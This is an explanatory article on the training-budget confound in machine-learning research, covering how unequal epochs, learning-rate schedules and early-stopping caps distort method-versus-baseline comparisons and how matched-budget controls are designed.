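# Training Budgets in Machine-Learning Comparisons: When a New Method Trains for Longer Than Its Baselines

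## What the training-budget confound is

In machine learning, a training-budget confound is a difference in the amount of training that coincides with a difference in method, so that a gain can't be attributed to either alone. It typically arises in papers that introduce a new method. For example, researchers might train their own model for 300 passes over the data, compare its score with that of an older model trained for 100 passes, and attribute the difference to the new method. With 200 more passes, the older model might have closed some or all of the gap, but the two scores alone don't show whether it would have.

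### What happens in a training run

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. The training program takes a small group of examples, called a batch, measures how wrong the model's answers are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. Each such update is a training step, and one pass over the whole training set is an epoch. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make 20 steps per epoch. Training for 100 epochs therefore takes 2,000 steps, or 1,000 if each batch holds 100 examples.

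The training budget is the amount of training that one run receives. Researchers measure it in epochs, steps, tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads), arithmetic operations or time, and a run that is much longer in one unit can be shorter in another. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) compares training recipes for ResNet-50, a 2015 image-recognition network that many later papers use as a point of comparison. The original recipe ran for 90 epochs in batches of 256 images, or about 450,000 steps. The longest of the paper's own recipes ran for 600 epochs in batches of 2,048, or about 375,000 steps. The newer run therefore took fewer steps even though it had more than six times as many epochs.

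Hyper-parameters are the settings that people fix before training starts, such as the number of epochs, the batch size, and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Most runs follow a schedule that changes the learning rate during training and usually brings it close to zero at the planned end, so a 100-epoch run differs from the first 100 epochs of a 300-epoch run. A published configuration is the set of hyper-parameters, including the number of epochs, in a method's original paper or code.

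Chance also affects the score. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the random order of the examples. Repeating a run with several seeds shows how much the score varies by chance alone. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 seeds on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points in accuracy.

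### Where the numbers in a results table come from

Most papers that propose a method include a table with a row for each method and a column for each benchmark, which is a public test with an agreed scoring rule. The new method is usually in the bottom row, and the rows above it are the baselines, the existing methods used for comparison.

Authors can fill a baseline row by copying a number from an earlier paper. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) traced the baseline scores in use for one benchmark, in which programs predict how users will rate films. The scores for all nine older methods used as baselines came from three papers that presented newer methods. Two of the nine are essentially the same method under different names, yet they scored 0.8256 and 0.803 on an error measure where lower is better. That gap is wider than the improvement from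 the first to the best of the new methods between 2013 and 2017, which was roughly 0.018. The cause in this case was careless set-up, not short training runs, but a copied score also depends on how long the baseline was trained, and readers of the new table seldom see the set-up or the training budget.

The other way is to rerun the baseline, normally with its original code and published configuration. Rerunning removes differences in data handling and scoring but keeps the original number of epochs.

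The new method has no published configuration to follow, so its developers choose the number of epochs themselves, usually after watching how the scores change.

*PERL* (2026), a paper on adapting an image-and-text model to new categories from a few labelled pictures, compares methods under both equal and unequal training budgets. In the main tables, every method trains for a single epoch. In the appendix, each competitor trains for its default number of epochs while the new method stays at one. The competitors that beat it there by less than 1.5 points took around a hundred times as many training steps. So the confound can also work against a new method, although the usual complaint is that it favours one.

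### Budgets for training, tuning and use

The training budget applies to a single run, while the tuning budget is the number of trial runs used to choose a method's settings. Fifty trials of 10 epochs take about as much computing time as five trials of 100 epochs, but they have a tenth of the training budget and ten times the tuning budget. The distinction matters because short trials can mislead. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run* recommends one fixed number of steps for all the trials in a study. It also warns that conclusions from runs at a tenth of the final length may not hold at a fifth, let alone at full length.

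Varoquaux's *survey of machine learning experimental methods at neurips2019 and iclr2020* summarises answers from authors at two leading conferences, with response rates of 36% and 49%. Most of those who ran experiments had optimised their baselines, typically about four of them, and the usual search took fewer than 50 model fits. These answers are self-reported, but they are evidence against the idea that baselines go untuned. But a baseline with a decent tuning budget can still be trained too briefly. Fifty trials of different learning rates, all at 100 epochs, don't show how the model would perform at 300.

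A third budget is for inference, the computation a trained model uses each time someone runs it. In *Geometry-Aware Tabular Diffusion*, Zagardo (2026) trained a generator of synthetic data tables for 20,000 epochs, compared with the baseline's published 8,000. The generator also used 1,000 steps to produce its output, compared with the baseline's 50. The paper includes a control for each difference.

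### Four runs and two answers

The numbers in this example are invented. A baseline has a published configuration of 100 epochs. The authors of a new method train theirs for 300. Suppose that somebody had run both methods at both lengths, with these accuracies in per cent:

| | 100 epochs | 300 epochs | Gain from longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.0 | 77.6 | 1.6 |
| New method | 76.4 | 78.4 | 2.0 |
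| Gain from the new method | 0.4 | 0.8 | |

The paper reports only two of the four runs. The baseline scores 76.0 after 100 epochs and the new method scores 78.4 after 300, a gain of 2.4 points.

A matched-budget control is an extra experiment that gives the new method and the baseline the same training budget. Matching down means retraining the new method at the baseline's 100 epochs, which leaves a gain of 0.4. Matching up means retraining the baseline at the new method's 300 epochs, which leaves a gain of 0.8. Some benchmark protocols have routinely included something close to matching down. Under the protocol in *USB* (2021), a benchmark for finding objects in images, participants who train for 150 epochs should also report results at 24 and 73 epochs, so that readers can judge the method at shorter budgets.

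Each control splits the reported gain into a part due to the method and a part due to the extra training. B is the baseline's score and M is the new method's, with the number of epochs in brackets.

- Matching up: 2.4 = [M(300) − B(300)] + [B(300) − B(100)] = 0.8 + 1.6.
- Matching down: 2.4 = [M(100) − B(100)] + [M(300) − M(100)] = 0.4 + 2.0.

In both lines the method part comes first. Both sums are exact, but they disagree about the method by a factor of two because the extra 200 epochs add 2.0 points to the new method and only 1.6 to the baseline. The 0.4-point difference appears only when the new method is combined with the longer run, which statisticians call an interaction. The whole gain therefore consists of 0.4 points from the method at the short length, 1.6 from the training that the baseline could also have had, and 0.4 from the interaction. Matching up counts the interaction as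 part of the method's gain, while matching down counts it as part of the gain from training.

The split a reader should prefer depends partly on how long they plan to train, and researchers disagree about what counts as fair. Either way, the method accounts for at most a third of the reported 2.4 points.

The baseline in this example is undertrained, meaning that it stopped before it reached the performance that more training would have given it. The original researchers may have stopped at 100 epochs because they lacked the budget for 300, so this is not necessarily a fault in their work. A mismatch in budgets also does not prove that a gain is spurious. If the baseline had still scored 76.0 after 300 epochs, the new method would have kept its full 2.4-point gain. The two published numbers are equally compatible with that outcome and with the baseline reaching 78.4, which would eliminate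 the gain.

Matching budgets also shrinks gains towards the size of the noise. If the invented scores varied from seed to seed as much as ResNet-50 did over those 100 runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. A gain of 2.4 points is far larger than that, but a gain of 0.4 is a little under three standard deviations, and a careful author would want several seeds before claiming it.

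Wightman and colleagues write accuracy as f(A, T, N), where A is the architecture (the network's design), T the training setting and N the measurement noise. The training budget is part of T. Published accuracies for ResNet-50 had ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%, a spread of 4.3 points with no intended change in A. Wightman and colleagues' recipes gave 78.1% at 100 epochs, 79.8% at 300 and 80.4% at 600, but the recipes also differed in other ingredients, so the rise can't be attributed to training length alone. Anyone who took a baseline from the bottom of the published range would have had a lead of several points before proposing anything new.

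### Why authors keep published configurations

None of this requires bad faith. The baseline's inventors chose its published configuration, and a rival who changes it risks being accused of making the baseline worse. Copying a published result also saves computing time. Reproducing older results in one codebase, with every detail matched, is extremely labour-intensive, according to *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), in which an MLCommons working group set out rules for comparing training methods.

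The new method's longer run is just as easy to defend. Google advises teams to err on the side of training longer if they have enough computing power, and notes that the ideal number of steps can change when the architecture or the data changes. An author who follows this advice and then reruns the baseline as published makes two sensible decisions that together produce the confound. The MLCommons group similarly observes that researchers seeking the best headline number naturally give their experiments a generous step budget. It adds that researchers have total control over their own baselines and can easily tilt a comparison by accident, for instance with a learning-rate schedule that happens to suit the new technique. Less careful experiments also take less work and tend to look more impressive.

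Researchers also have little incentive to improve baselines because, as Rendle and colleagues point out, the research community does not usually regard a better score from an old method as worth publishing. They also argue that getting the inventors' number by rerunning the inventors' code, a common defence of baselines, shows that the result is reproducible but not that the set-up was good. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, recommends caution with any comparison that rests on published figures. It suggests implementing every model afresh and optimising each one to the same degree, which is a lot of work for a small group with four baselines.

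### The wider fault of misattributed gains

The training-budget confound belongs to a family of errors that Lipton and Steinhardt described early on in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). One of their four complaints was that researchers often fail to identify where their empirical gains come from. Researchers propose several changes at once and skip ablation studies, which remove one component at a time, so readers believe that every change was necessary.

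Their clearest example is work by Melis and colleagues on a series of published improvements that earlier authors had credited to complex new network designs. The improvements came from better hyper-parameter tuning. On equal footing, a plain LSTM, a type of network hardly modified since 1997, topped the leaderboard. The confound in that case was tuning rather than the length of the runs, but the mistake is the same, because the earlier authors changed the design and the training together and credited the design.

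Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that reviewers' taste for technical novelty was part of the cause, and admitted they had fallen into such patterns themselves. They asked authors to work out what worked and why, not only how well. They also took seriously the objection that such checks take too much work. The breakthrough 2012 paper on ImageNet classification combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary, yet the result was so large and the experiments so demanding that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it. They answered that in many cases the extra work takes only a few days.

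The extra training needed to match budgets depends heavily on whether the new method is trained for less time or the baselines for longer. If the invented paper had four baselines, all published at 100 epochs, retraining the new method would take one run of 100 epochs, while retraining the baselines would take four runs of 300.

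## Why training length changes a comparison

In the invented example above, the extra epochs helped the new method more than the baseline. Unequal gains are normal because methods learn at different speeds, so the size of a gap depends on when it is measured. Training length also sets the learning-rate schedule, and a cap on epochs can stop one method early without affecting another.

### Learning curves rise at different speeds

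A learning curve plots a model's score against the amount of training it has received. *No Second Run* (2026) fitted such curves to several language models as they trained on more data after their initial training. For most of them, the score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Each of these curves can be described by the model's score at the first checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through a run) and the points it gains per doubling.

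In a hypothetical comparison, method A starts at 70 points and gains 1 point each time the training budget doubles, while method B starts at 68 and gains 1.5. After two doublings A leads by 72 to 71, after four they are level at 74, and after six B leads by 77 to 76. A researcher who trained both methods with 4 times the initial budget would conclude that A is better, and one who used 64 times would conclude that B is better, even though both experiments were sound.

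*ZERITH V2.5* (2026) gives the condition for curves of any shape, in a comparison between training a model directly and training it in stages. The staged model is behind by D points when its first stage ends, at step τ. Its lead at a later step T is

Δ(T) = −D + ∫ [r_S(u) − r_D(u)] du,

where the integral runs from τ to T, and r_S and r_D are the speeds at which the staged and direct models improve at step u. The staged model draws level when its accumulated advantage equals D. If that advantage levels off below D, it never catches up at any budget. The crossing point also depends on the unit of training budget, because one of the two may use more tokens or more time per step.

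Two measurements from 2026 show that longer training can widen or narrow a gap. In *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures. They compared two training sets of equal size, one with 400 different pictures per category and the other with 25 pictures per category, each repeated 16 times. They then used a separate classifier to measure how often the generated pictures belonged to the requested category.

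| Training set | Accuracy at 10,000 steps | Accuracy at 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 25 pictures, repeated 16 times | 93.92 | 94.00 |
| 400 different pictures | 56.63 | 80.00 |
| Gap | 37.29 | 14.00 |

The gap is between training sets rather than methods, and both models always trained for the same number of steps, so this isn't an example of the confound. But it shows how much a gap can depend on when training stops. By step 10,000, the model trained on few distinct pictures had stopped improving, while the other still had at least 23 points to gain. The data don't show whether the remaining 14-point gap would also disappear with more steps.

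*Does Transolver really need a Transformer?* (Wen and Mishra, 2026) compares the Transolver network with versions that have parts removed. Transolver predicts physical quantities, such as the air pressure around a car, at many points in space. It pools the points into a small number of groups, uses a mechanism called attention to exchange information between the groups, and passes the result back to the points. Wen and Mishra divided the error of each reduced version by the error of the full network. On simulated SUVs, they repeated this at training lengths from 10,000 to 50,000 steps and found that the gap grew with longer training.

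Removing only the attention made almost no difference at any training length. The error was 0.996 to 1.009 times the full model's on the car's surface and 1.015 to 1.035 times in the surrounding air. Removing all exchange of information between points raised the error much more, and the gap grew with training, from 1.52 to 1.62 times the full model's error on the surface and from 2.43 to 3.24 times in the air. Wen and Mishra's theory suggests a likely reason. Pressure at one point depends on the shape of the whole car, so a network that treats each point separately has a minimum error that no increase in its size can remove. The full network has no such minimum, so its advantage grows with longer training.

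Other methods mostly reach the same result sooner. *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models* (2025) tested a new method on images of handwritten digits, using 2.15% of the training data. The method cut the average time to reach 80% accuracy from 34.2 epochs to 20.0. The main experiments on this task ran for 30 epochs, so on those averages the new method would reach 80% and the baseline would not. After 100 epochs the difference in accuracy was 0.12 points, with an uncertainty of 0.47. Faster learning is useful, but a 30-epoch table might suggest a higher final accuracy, which the 100-epoch results don't show.

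Longer training can reverse a result. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) remeasured six comparisons between training recipes after three epochs instead of one. Four changed sign and two fell within the noise. The reversed results are uncertain, since three repeats of one comparison gave −0.062, +0.010 and −0.015. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the one-epoch conclusions than for the opposite conclusions. Rankings of optimizers, the rules that turn measured errors into weight updates, can also reverse during training.

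### An unfinished long run is not a short run

Under a linear schedule, the learning rate at epoch e of a run planned for T epochs is the starting rate multiplied by (1 − e/T). With a starting rate of 0.1, runs of 100 and 300 epochs look like this:

| Epoch | Rate in the 100-epoch run | Rate in the 300-epoch run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0 (end) | 0.067 |
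| 200 | | 0.033 |
| 300 | | 0 (end) |

At epoch 100, the short run has finished, and its last steps were tiny. The long run is still at two-thirds of its starting learning rate, and its rate has averaged 0.083 over those 100 epochs, against 0.050 for the short run. Because each step uses a small random batch, large steps keep the weights fluctuating, and they settle only when the steps become small. The long run hasn't reached that phase, so its checkpoint at epoch 100 will usually score worse than a finished 100-epoch run, even though both models have seen every example 100 times.

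This rules out two shortcuts for matching budgets. The first is to match down by reading the new method's score at epoch 100 of its 300-epoch run, which will probably understate the method. The second is to match up by continuing the baseline's finished run for another 200 epochs. The baseline's learning rate has already reached zero, so its weights would no longer move, and raising the rate again would create a new schedule that nobody planned.

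In *Budgeted Training*, Li, Yumer and Ramanan (2019) measured how much accuracy a model loses when training stops before its learning-rate schedule is complete. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories. Training for 200 epochs, with the learning rate cut to a tenth at the halfway point, gave 94.3% accuracy. Stopping that run at epoch 100, before the cut could take effect, gave 87.5%. Compressing the whole schedule into 100 epochs, with the cut at epoch 50, gave 93.9%. Halving the training therefore lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and leaving the schedule unfinished lowered it by another 6.4.

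### Li and colleagues on fixed budgets

That test was part of a larger study of a practical question: what is the best performance a model can reach within a fixed number of training steps? On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues set the full budget at 200 epochs and also trained at 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of it, with three runs in each case. They compared a constant learning rate with exponential decay, with schedules that drop the rate once or several times, and with smooth curves that reach zero or nearly zero at the end. They rescaled every schedule to fit each budget. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

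| Schedule | 2 epochs | 20 epochs | 100 epochs | 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 57.5 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 87.7 |
| Exponential (factor 0.97) | 54.7 | 89.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| One drop, halfway | 58.5 | 90.6 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Cosine | 63.4 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Linear | 66.2 | 92.2 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

The cosine schedule, which follows half a cosine wave down from its peak, does about as well as the linear one except in the shortest runs. The exponential schedule, with its decay factor tuned for the task, came within 0.1 points of the linear schedule at 200 epochs but trailed it by 11.5 points at 2 epochs. A baseline's schedule can therefore work well at its published length and poorly at another.

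On larger tasks, Li and colleagues then compared the linear schedule with the standard schedules with sudden drops. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the linear schedule scored 30.6% against 20.4% with one epoch of training, and the two were level at 69.3% with 100 epochs. On video classification, it still led at the full budget, 72.2% to 71.3%. On the other tasks, including finding objects in photographs, its clear advantages were at the smaller budgets.

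Li and colleagues argue for decaying the learning rate to zero because of its effect on the full gradient, which measures how steeply the error over the whole training set would change if the weights moved. When the full gradient is close to zero, no small change to the weights reduces the error much, and the run has settled. At every budget they tried, the full gradient shrank with the learning rate and vanished when the rate reached zero, which they called budgeted convergence. When they stopped an exponential schedule at 50 epochs without rescaling it, the size of the gradient was still about 1.5. So a short run can also settle if its learning rate falls to zero by the end, though at a worse solution than a long run would find.

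Lowering the learning rate too early also slows later progress, and reducing the training error quickly at first doesn't guarantee a better final result. AMSGrad, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the training error quickly at first, but the linear schedule overtook it at every budget. The same happened to a schedule that periodically restarts at a high rate. Li and colleagues said they didn't know exactly how the learning rate controls the gradient.

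### Recent work on schedules and length

The same problem occurs in language models at a larger scale. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters (weights) on budgets from about 3.3 billion tokens to 32 times that. They tuned a separate cosine run for each budget. Intermediate checkpoints from the longest run were substantially worse than the runs tuned to finish at those points.

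Such a mismatch can be accidental. In some runs for *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the researchers left the schedule length unset, so the training software derived it from a default budget of a trillion tokens. The resulting schedule had 20,345,053 steps, and the learning rate climbed to its peak over the first 20,345, a phase called warm-up. The researchers took the models at step 2,000, when the rate had reached 9.83% of its peak. Runs with a larger model also stopped at step 2,000, but they used a 20,000-step schedule with a short warm-up, and the rate was at 98.0% of its peak. A table that listed only step counts would show 2,000 for both. The paper's main comparison avoids the problem because both of its methods used the same long schedule.

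One remedy is the warmup–stable–decay schedule, in which the learning rate climbs, stays constant for most of the run and falls only at the end. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers kept the main run at a constant rate. When they needed a finished model, they copied the run and decayed the rate only in the copy, so the original could continue. In their trial at 100,000 steps, a decay over 20,000 steps gave a lower final error than a cosine schedule.

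A run on this schedule looks poor until its decay begins. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UTA*, trained a language model with a billion parameters under several schedules and recorded its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

| Schedule (lower perplexity is better) | Step 8,000 | Step 16,000 | Step 25,000 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 20.14 | 16.32 | 15.41 |
| Linear | 19.96 | 16.49 | 15.10 |
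| Warmup–stable–decay | 20.60 | 17.94 | 14.94 |

At step 16,000 the last schedule is about 1.5 behind the other two, but it finishes ahead of both. Tang, Yang and colleagues also qualify the older advice about decaying the learning rate to zero. In their smaller models, stopping the decay at 10% of the peak rate worked better for every schedule they tested. With linear decay on a 130-million-parameter model, perplexity was 21.43 when the decay stopped at 10% and 21.89 when it went to zero. Their runs were fairly short, at most 25,000 steps, so their result and the older advice may apply to different conditions.

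Meterez and colleagues trained models without planning when training would end. They either held the learning rate constant or shrank it by a rule that ignores the final length, and they evaluated a running average of recent weights instead of the latest ones. With settings chosen at 4 times the smallest budget, the loss of a single constant-rate run stayed within 0.0051 of the loss of separately tuned cosine runs, up to 32 times the smallest budget. Researchers who trained this way could get fair scores at many lengths from one run. But the evidence comes from two small models and one optimizer, and most published baselines use schedules with a fixed end.

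Rankings can change with training length even when every run finishes its schedule. In *Stepsize anything*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained separate, complete runs of 75, 150 and 300 epochs for each of seven schedules. At 75 epochs on CIFAR-100, the 100-category version of the tiny-picture test, a schedule that repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate scored 1.8 points higher than the traditional one, which lowers the rate in sudden drops. It scored 1.8 points lower at 150 epochs and 2.5 points lower at 300. Their own schedule led in eight of the nine combinations of task and length.

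Other hyper-parameters also depend on training length. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) examined how well short runs predict the best warm-up for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. Reusing the warm-up length that worked best up to step 20,000 left the longer runs 0.0093 above the best available loss on average, compared with 0.0028 for a formula fitted to the learning curves. A baseline that keeps its published settings over a longer run may therefore still be at a disadvantage, although the difference here was small.

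Training length also affects claims about speed, because a shorter schedule reaches a modest target sooner. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) reports a method that reached 90% accuracy in 47 epochs of a 200-epoch schedule. With its schedule compressed to 60 epochs, the baseline reached 90% in 39 epochs, but its best accuracy was 94.55%, about 0.9 points below the full-length baseline. With a 100-epoch schedule, the baseline matched the new method's accuracy of about 95.0% and took 58 epochs to reach 90%. At equal final accuracy, the new method therefore reached 90% 11 epochs sooner.

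### Epoch caps and early stopping

Early stopping is meant to save researchers from having to choose a training length. After each epoch, the program scores the model on validation data, which are examples kept out of training. It ends the run when the score has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience. In principle, each method then trains for as long as it needs.

Most programs also have a maximum number of epochs. Suppose two methods both use early stopping with a patience of 20 epochs and a cap of 100. The faster method peaks at epoch 40 and stops at 60. The slower one would peak at epoch 180, but the cap ends its run at 100, while its score is still rising. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) found that 21 of 23 capped runs improved with more epochs.

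A low cap on training length can mislead researchers about a whole class of models. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares ways of sorting products for price statistics. An earlier version of its benchmark trained two neural networks for a fixed 8 epochs, and both ranked below every other model in every category. With 40 epochs, one network rose from 0.946 to 0.962 on a combined accuracy score, and the other gained a similar amount. Three simpler models were 0.003 apart, so training for 8 epochs instead of 40 had about five times as much effect as the choice among those models. With early stopping, the first network scored 0.955. It may have scored lower than the 40-epoch version because it trained on only 80% of the training data, with the rest kept for validation.

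Early stopping also works poorly with learning-rate schedules that decay to zero, because much of the accuracy gain comes at the end, when the rate is small. Li and colleagues found that the best checkpoint came on average 81% of the way through a run with a constant learning rate, and 98.6% of the way through with a linear schedule. A best epoch close to the cap is therefore a warning sign that the budget was too small when the learning rate is constant, but it is expected under linear decay, even with a generous budget.

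Limits on computing time also cap training length. In one of their airflow tests, Wen and Mishra compared all versions of Transolver at step 140,000 of a 250,000-step cosine schedule, the last step every version reached in a 12-hour run. The comparison was even-handed, but no version had finished training, and the learning rate was still at roughly 40% of its peak. In another test, on car surfaces, they gave the versions equal time instead of equal steps. The version without any exchange between points runs faster, so it completed 250,000 steps while the full network completed about 184,000, but its error was still 1.5 times the full network's.

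### When extra training adds nothing or does harm

Training for longer helps only a model that is still improving. Li and colleagues' single-drop schedule scored 94.23% after 100 epochs and 94.26% after 200, a difference well within the variation between runs. The generator that trained on repeated pictures gained 0.08 points when its training steps were doubled. If a baseline has levelled off in this way, the new method gets no unfair advantage from a longer run.

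Past a certain point, further training can make a model overfit, meaning that it fits the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) reports something close to this across runs with the same number of epochs. Raising a setting that affects the selection of training examples cut the final training error from 0.483 to 0.001 but increased the 95th-percentile test error from 0.910 to 3.320. Raising the learning rate tenfold also cut the final training error, from 0.208 to 0.003. So equal epochs don't guarantee equal progress, and a method that learns faster may also start to overfit sooner.

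Whether a comparison favours the longer training run can depend on what it measures. Yin and colleagues were mainly interested in copying, and counted how many of a set of training pictures the generator reproduced at least once. With 400 different pictures per category, doubling the steps raised accuracy by 23 points but also increased the share of copied pictures from 18% to 30%.

Matching training lengths can also distort a comparison if the extra training harms the baseline. If the baseline peaks at 100 epochs and has overfitted by 300, retraining it for 300 epochs to match the new method lowers its score, so the new method's lead is larger than in the original table.

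## How a matched-budget control is designed

When researchers give a new method and its baseline equal training budgets, the result can still depend on what they count as a fair comparison, which runs they lengthen or shorten, which other settings they change along with the length, and what unit they measure the budget in.

### Three standards of fairness

Under the published-settings standard, every method runs at its published configuration. This avoids accusations that a rival method was deliberately given bad settings, and other researchers can repeat the comparison from public code. The comparison shows what a user would get by downloading each method and running it unchanged, but it can't show whether a better idea or a longer run produced the gain.

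A baseline's published results can also be far from what it achieves when retrained. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) measures gains against accuracies stored in a model zoo, a public collection of trained models. The researchers retrained 19 of the baseline models. Stored accuracies were 12.8 points below retrained ones for the four models their procedure had selected, while the average differences in the other groups were only 2.2 and 1.4 points. Selection probably explains the contrast, because models with unusually low stored scores seem to have the most room for improvement. Across the retrained models, about a fifth of a gain over a stored accuracy remained after retraining, although the correlation between the two measurements was only 0.43.

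The equal-budget standard gives every method the same training budget and leaves the other published hyper-parameters unchanged. This removes the difference that causes the confound, and readers can easily check it. But a baseline tuned for 100 epochs may be at a disadvantage when trained for 300 and compared with a new method tuned for 300.

The tuned standard gives every method the same training budget and then searches for the best settings for each within it. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to test techniques for speeding up language-model training. It shows which method is best for a given amount of computing power. But the search takes a lot of computation, and every method must also get the same tuning budget.

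Giving each method the same number of tuning trials doesn't ensure equal tuning, as Le (2026) points out in *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport*. The paper introduced an optimizer called PolyStep and gave it and each rival two rounds of nine trial configurations. In the image experiments, a PolyStep trial ran for 10 epochs, a third of the final training length, while the trials of several rivals received only 0.5% of a reference budget.

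In the invented example from earlier, suppose that retuning the learning rate for 300 epochs raises the baseline from 77.6 to 78.0, while the new method, already tuned at that length, stays at 78.4. Retuning would then halve the new method's lead, from 0.8 to 0.4.

| Standard | Baseline | New method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published settings | 76.0 (100 epochs) | 78.4 (300 epochs) | 2.4 |
| Equal budget | 77.6 (300 epochs) | 78.4 (300 epochs) | 0.8 |
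| Tuned at equal budget | 78.0 (300 epochs) | 78.4 (300 epochs) | 0.4 |

All three leads are correct, but they measure different things. Claiming that the new method itself is better requires at least the equal-budget comparison, and a 0.8-point lead over an untuned baseline is still open to doubt.

### Two objections to retraining baselines

Matching budgets may handicap a baseline by moving it off its original settings, for instance by making it overfit. Kaddour and colleagues describe a likely case involving layer dropping, a technique that skips random parts of a language model at each training step. The original layer-dropping experiments ran for 186 epochs on a dataset where the original BERT language model had trained for 40, and the paper reported no baseline with a shorter schedule. When Kaddour and colleagues repeated the experiment for roughly 180 epochs on a cut-down dataset,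 the standard model overfitted and layer dropping reduced the damage. An equal budget of that length therefore favours the new technique.

Longer training can hurt a baseline, so it helps to report its results at both the published length and the longer one. If the longer run scores lower, the published-length result remains the one to beat, and if it scores higher, readers can see by how much. The choice between the two versions should be based on validation data, because taking the higher of two test scores favours the baseline by chance. The average gain is about 0.06 points when two equally good runs each vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. It also helps to reproduce the published score at the published length first. If that run falls well short, the new set-up is probably at fault, and the longer run would have the same problem.

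The other objection is that matching takes too much compute, which applies mainly to matching up. Suppose the invented paper already includes several runs of each of its four baselines at 100 epochs, and each retrained method needs ten more runs, five to try different learning rates and five with different seeds at the best one. Matching down retrains only the new method and takes 1,000 epochs in total, while matching up retrains all four baselines and takes 12,000. So researchers who don't have the compute to retrain their baselines can usually still retrain their own method.

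Matching down tests the gain only at the shorter length, so a method that needs long training may lose its lead at 100 epochs but still beat an equally trained baseline at 300. The result is more informative if the new method keeps its lead at 100 epochs with settings chosen for 300, because those settings put it at a disadvantage.

Authors can also save money by running the control on a small part of their experiments. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), a paper on finding and editing the information that a language model holds internally, retrains an established method called DAS for one task, one model and one layer. DAS and six versions of the new method each trained for 768 steps on 12,256 examples, with the same batch sizes, and the researchers scored the final checkpoints over three seeds. DAS scored 91.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and the new versions scored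 between 87.6% and 92.0%. The best new version's lead of 0.3 points was well within that standard deviation. The control did not equalise the selection of training examples, which differed between methods.

### Running the control

Researchers should fix the budgets before they see any results. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) warns against switching to an arbitrarily shorter running time to improve a disappointing result. A statistical test on a result obtained this way means little, because the researchers have in effect tried several tests and kept the one they liked.

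Matching down and matching up together give results for both methods at both lengths, so readers can see any interaction between method and training length. A sweep over several budgets also shows where the new method's lead appears or disappears. Scores often rise with the logarithm of the budget, so it makes sense to double the length each time, for example with separate runs of 50, 100, 200 and 400 epochs. The three shorter runs together take 350 epochs, fewer than the longest run alone.

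*Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) shows why comparing methods at one budget may not be enough. Its method uses part of the budget to build and check candidate improvements to a language model, and the rest for ordinary training. With its default settings, it uses 23.7% more budget than the baseline, so the researchers compared all methods at equal total budgets, with three seeds. The new method had the lowest average score at 0.8 times the default budget and the highest from 1.0 times onward. The extra work helps only if enough budget remains for ordinary training.

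The shortest run in a sweep must be long enough to train a model properly. *CyFM* (2026) compared cylindrical and Cartesian representations of complex numbers in a speech generator. After two epochs, a Cartesian version had the lower error in the setting with 100 generation steps. But the learning rate had fallen to its minimum within those two epochs while the training error was still dropping. After both 10 and 40 epochs, with five seeds, the cylindrical versions did better.

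Each budget needs its own complete learning-rate schedule. *GradReason* (2026), for example, gives every baseline budget a cosine schedule that ends at zero. In *Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment* (2026), a study that matches recordings of brain activity to videos, the original budget was too short for two sets of models trained from random weights, so the researchers retrained them from the beginning for 800 epochs and stretched the schedule over the whole run.

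The window for choosing the best checkpoint must also scale with the length of the run. If a 100-epoch run chooses among checkpoints from epochs 50 to 100, a 300-epoch run should choose among those from epochs 150 to 300. With the old window, it would pick a checkpoint saved while the learning rate was still high. A run with more checkpoints also has more chances of a lucky score. The brain-recording study saved a checkpoint every 25 epochs, which gave 15 for most runs and 31 for the 800-epoch ones. If checkpoint scores varied independently, choosing the best of 31 rather than the best of 15 would raise the selected score by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. Saving the same number of checkpoints in every run avoids this, as does always using the last one.

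A matched-budget control should retune at least the learning rate. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares ways of adapting a pretrained model to a new task. The researchers trained a separate run of each baseline at each epoch budget, with the cosine schedule and warm-up scaled to that budget. They tried five learning rates, from a tenth of the published value to ten times it, and chose among them using validation data. No baseline beat the new method at any budget. The new method updates about 15% of the model's weights, far more than the baselines, so the researchers also let three baselines update a similar share. One gained 3.1 points at 10 epochs, but none beat the new method.

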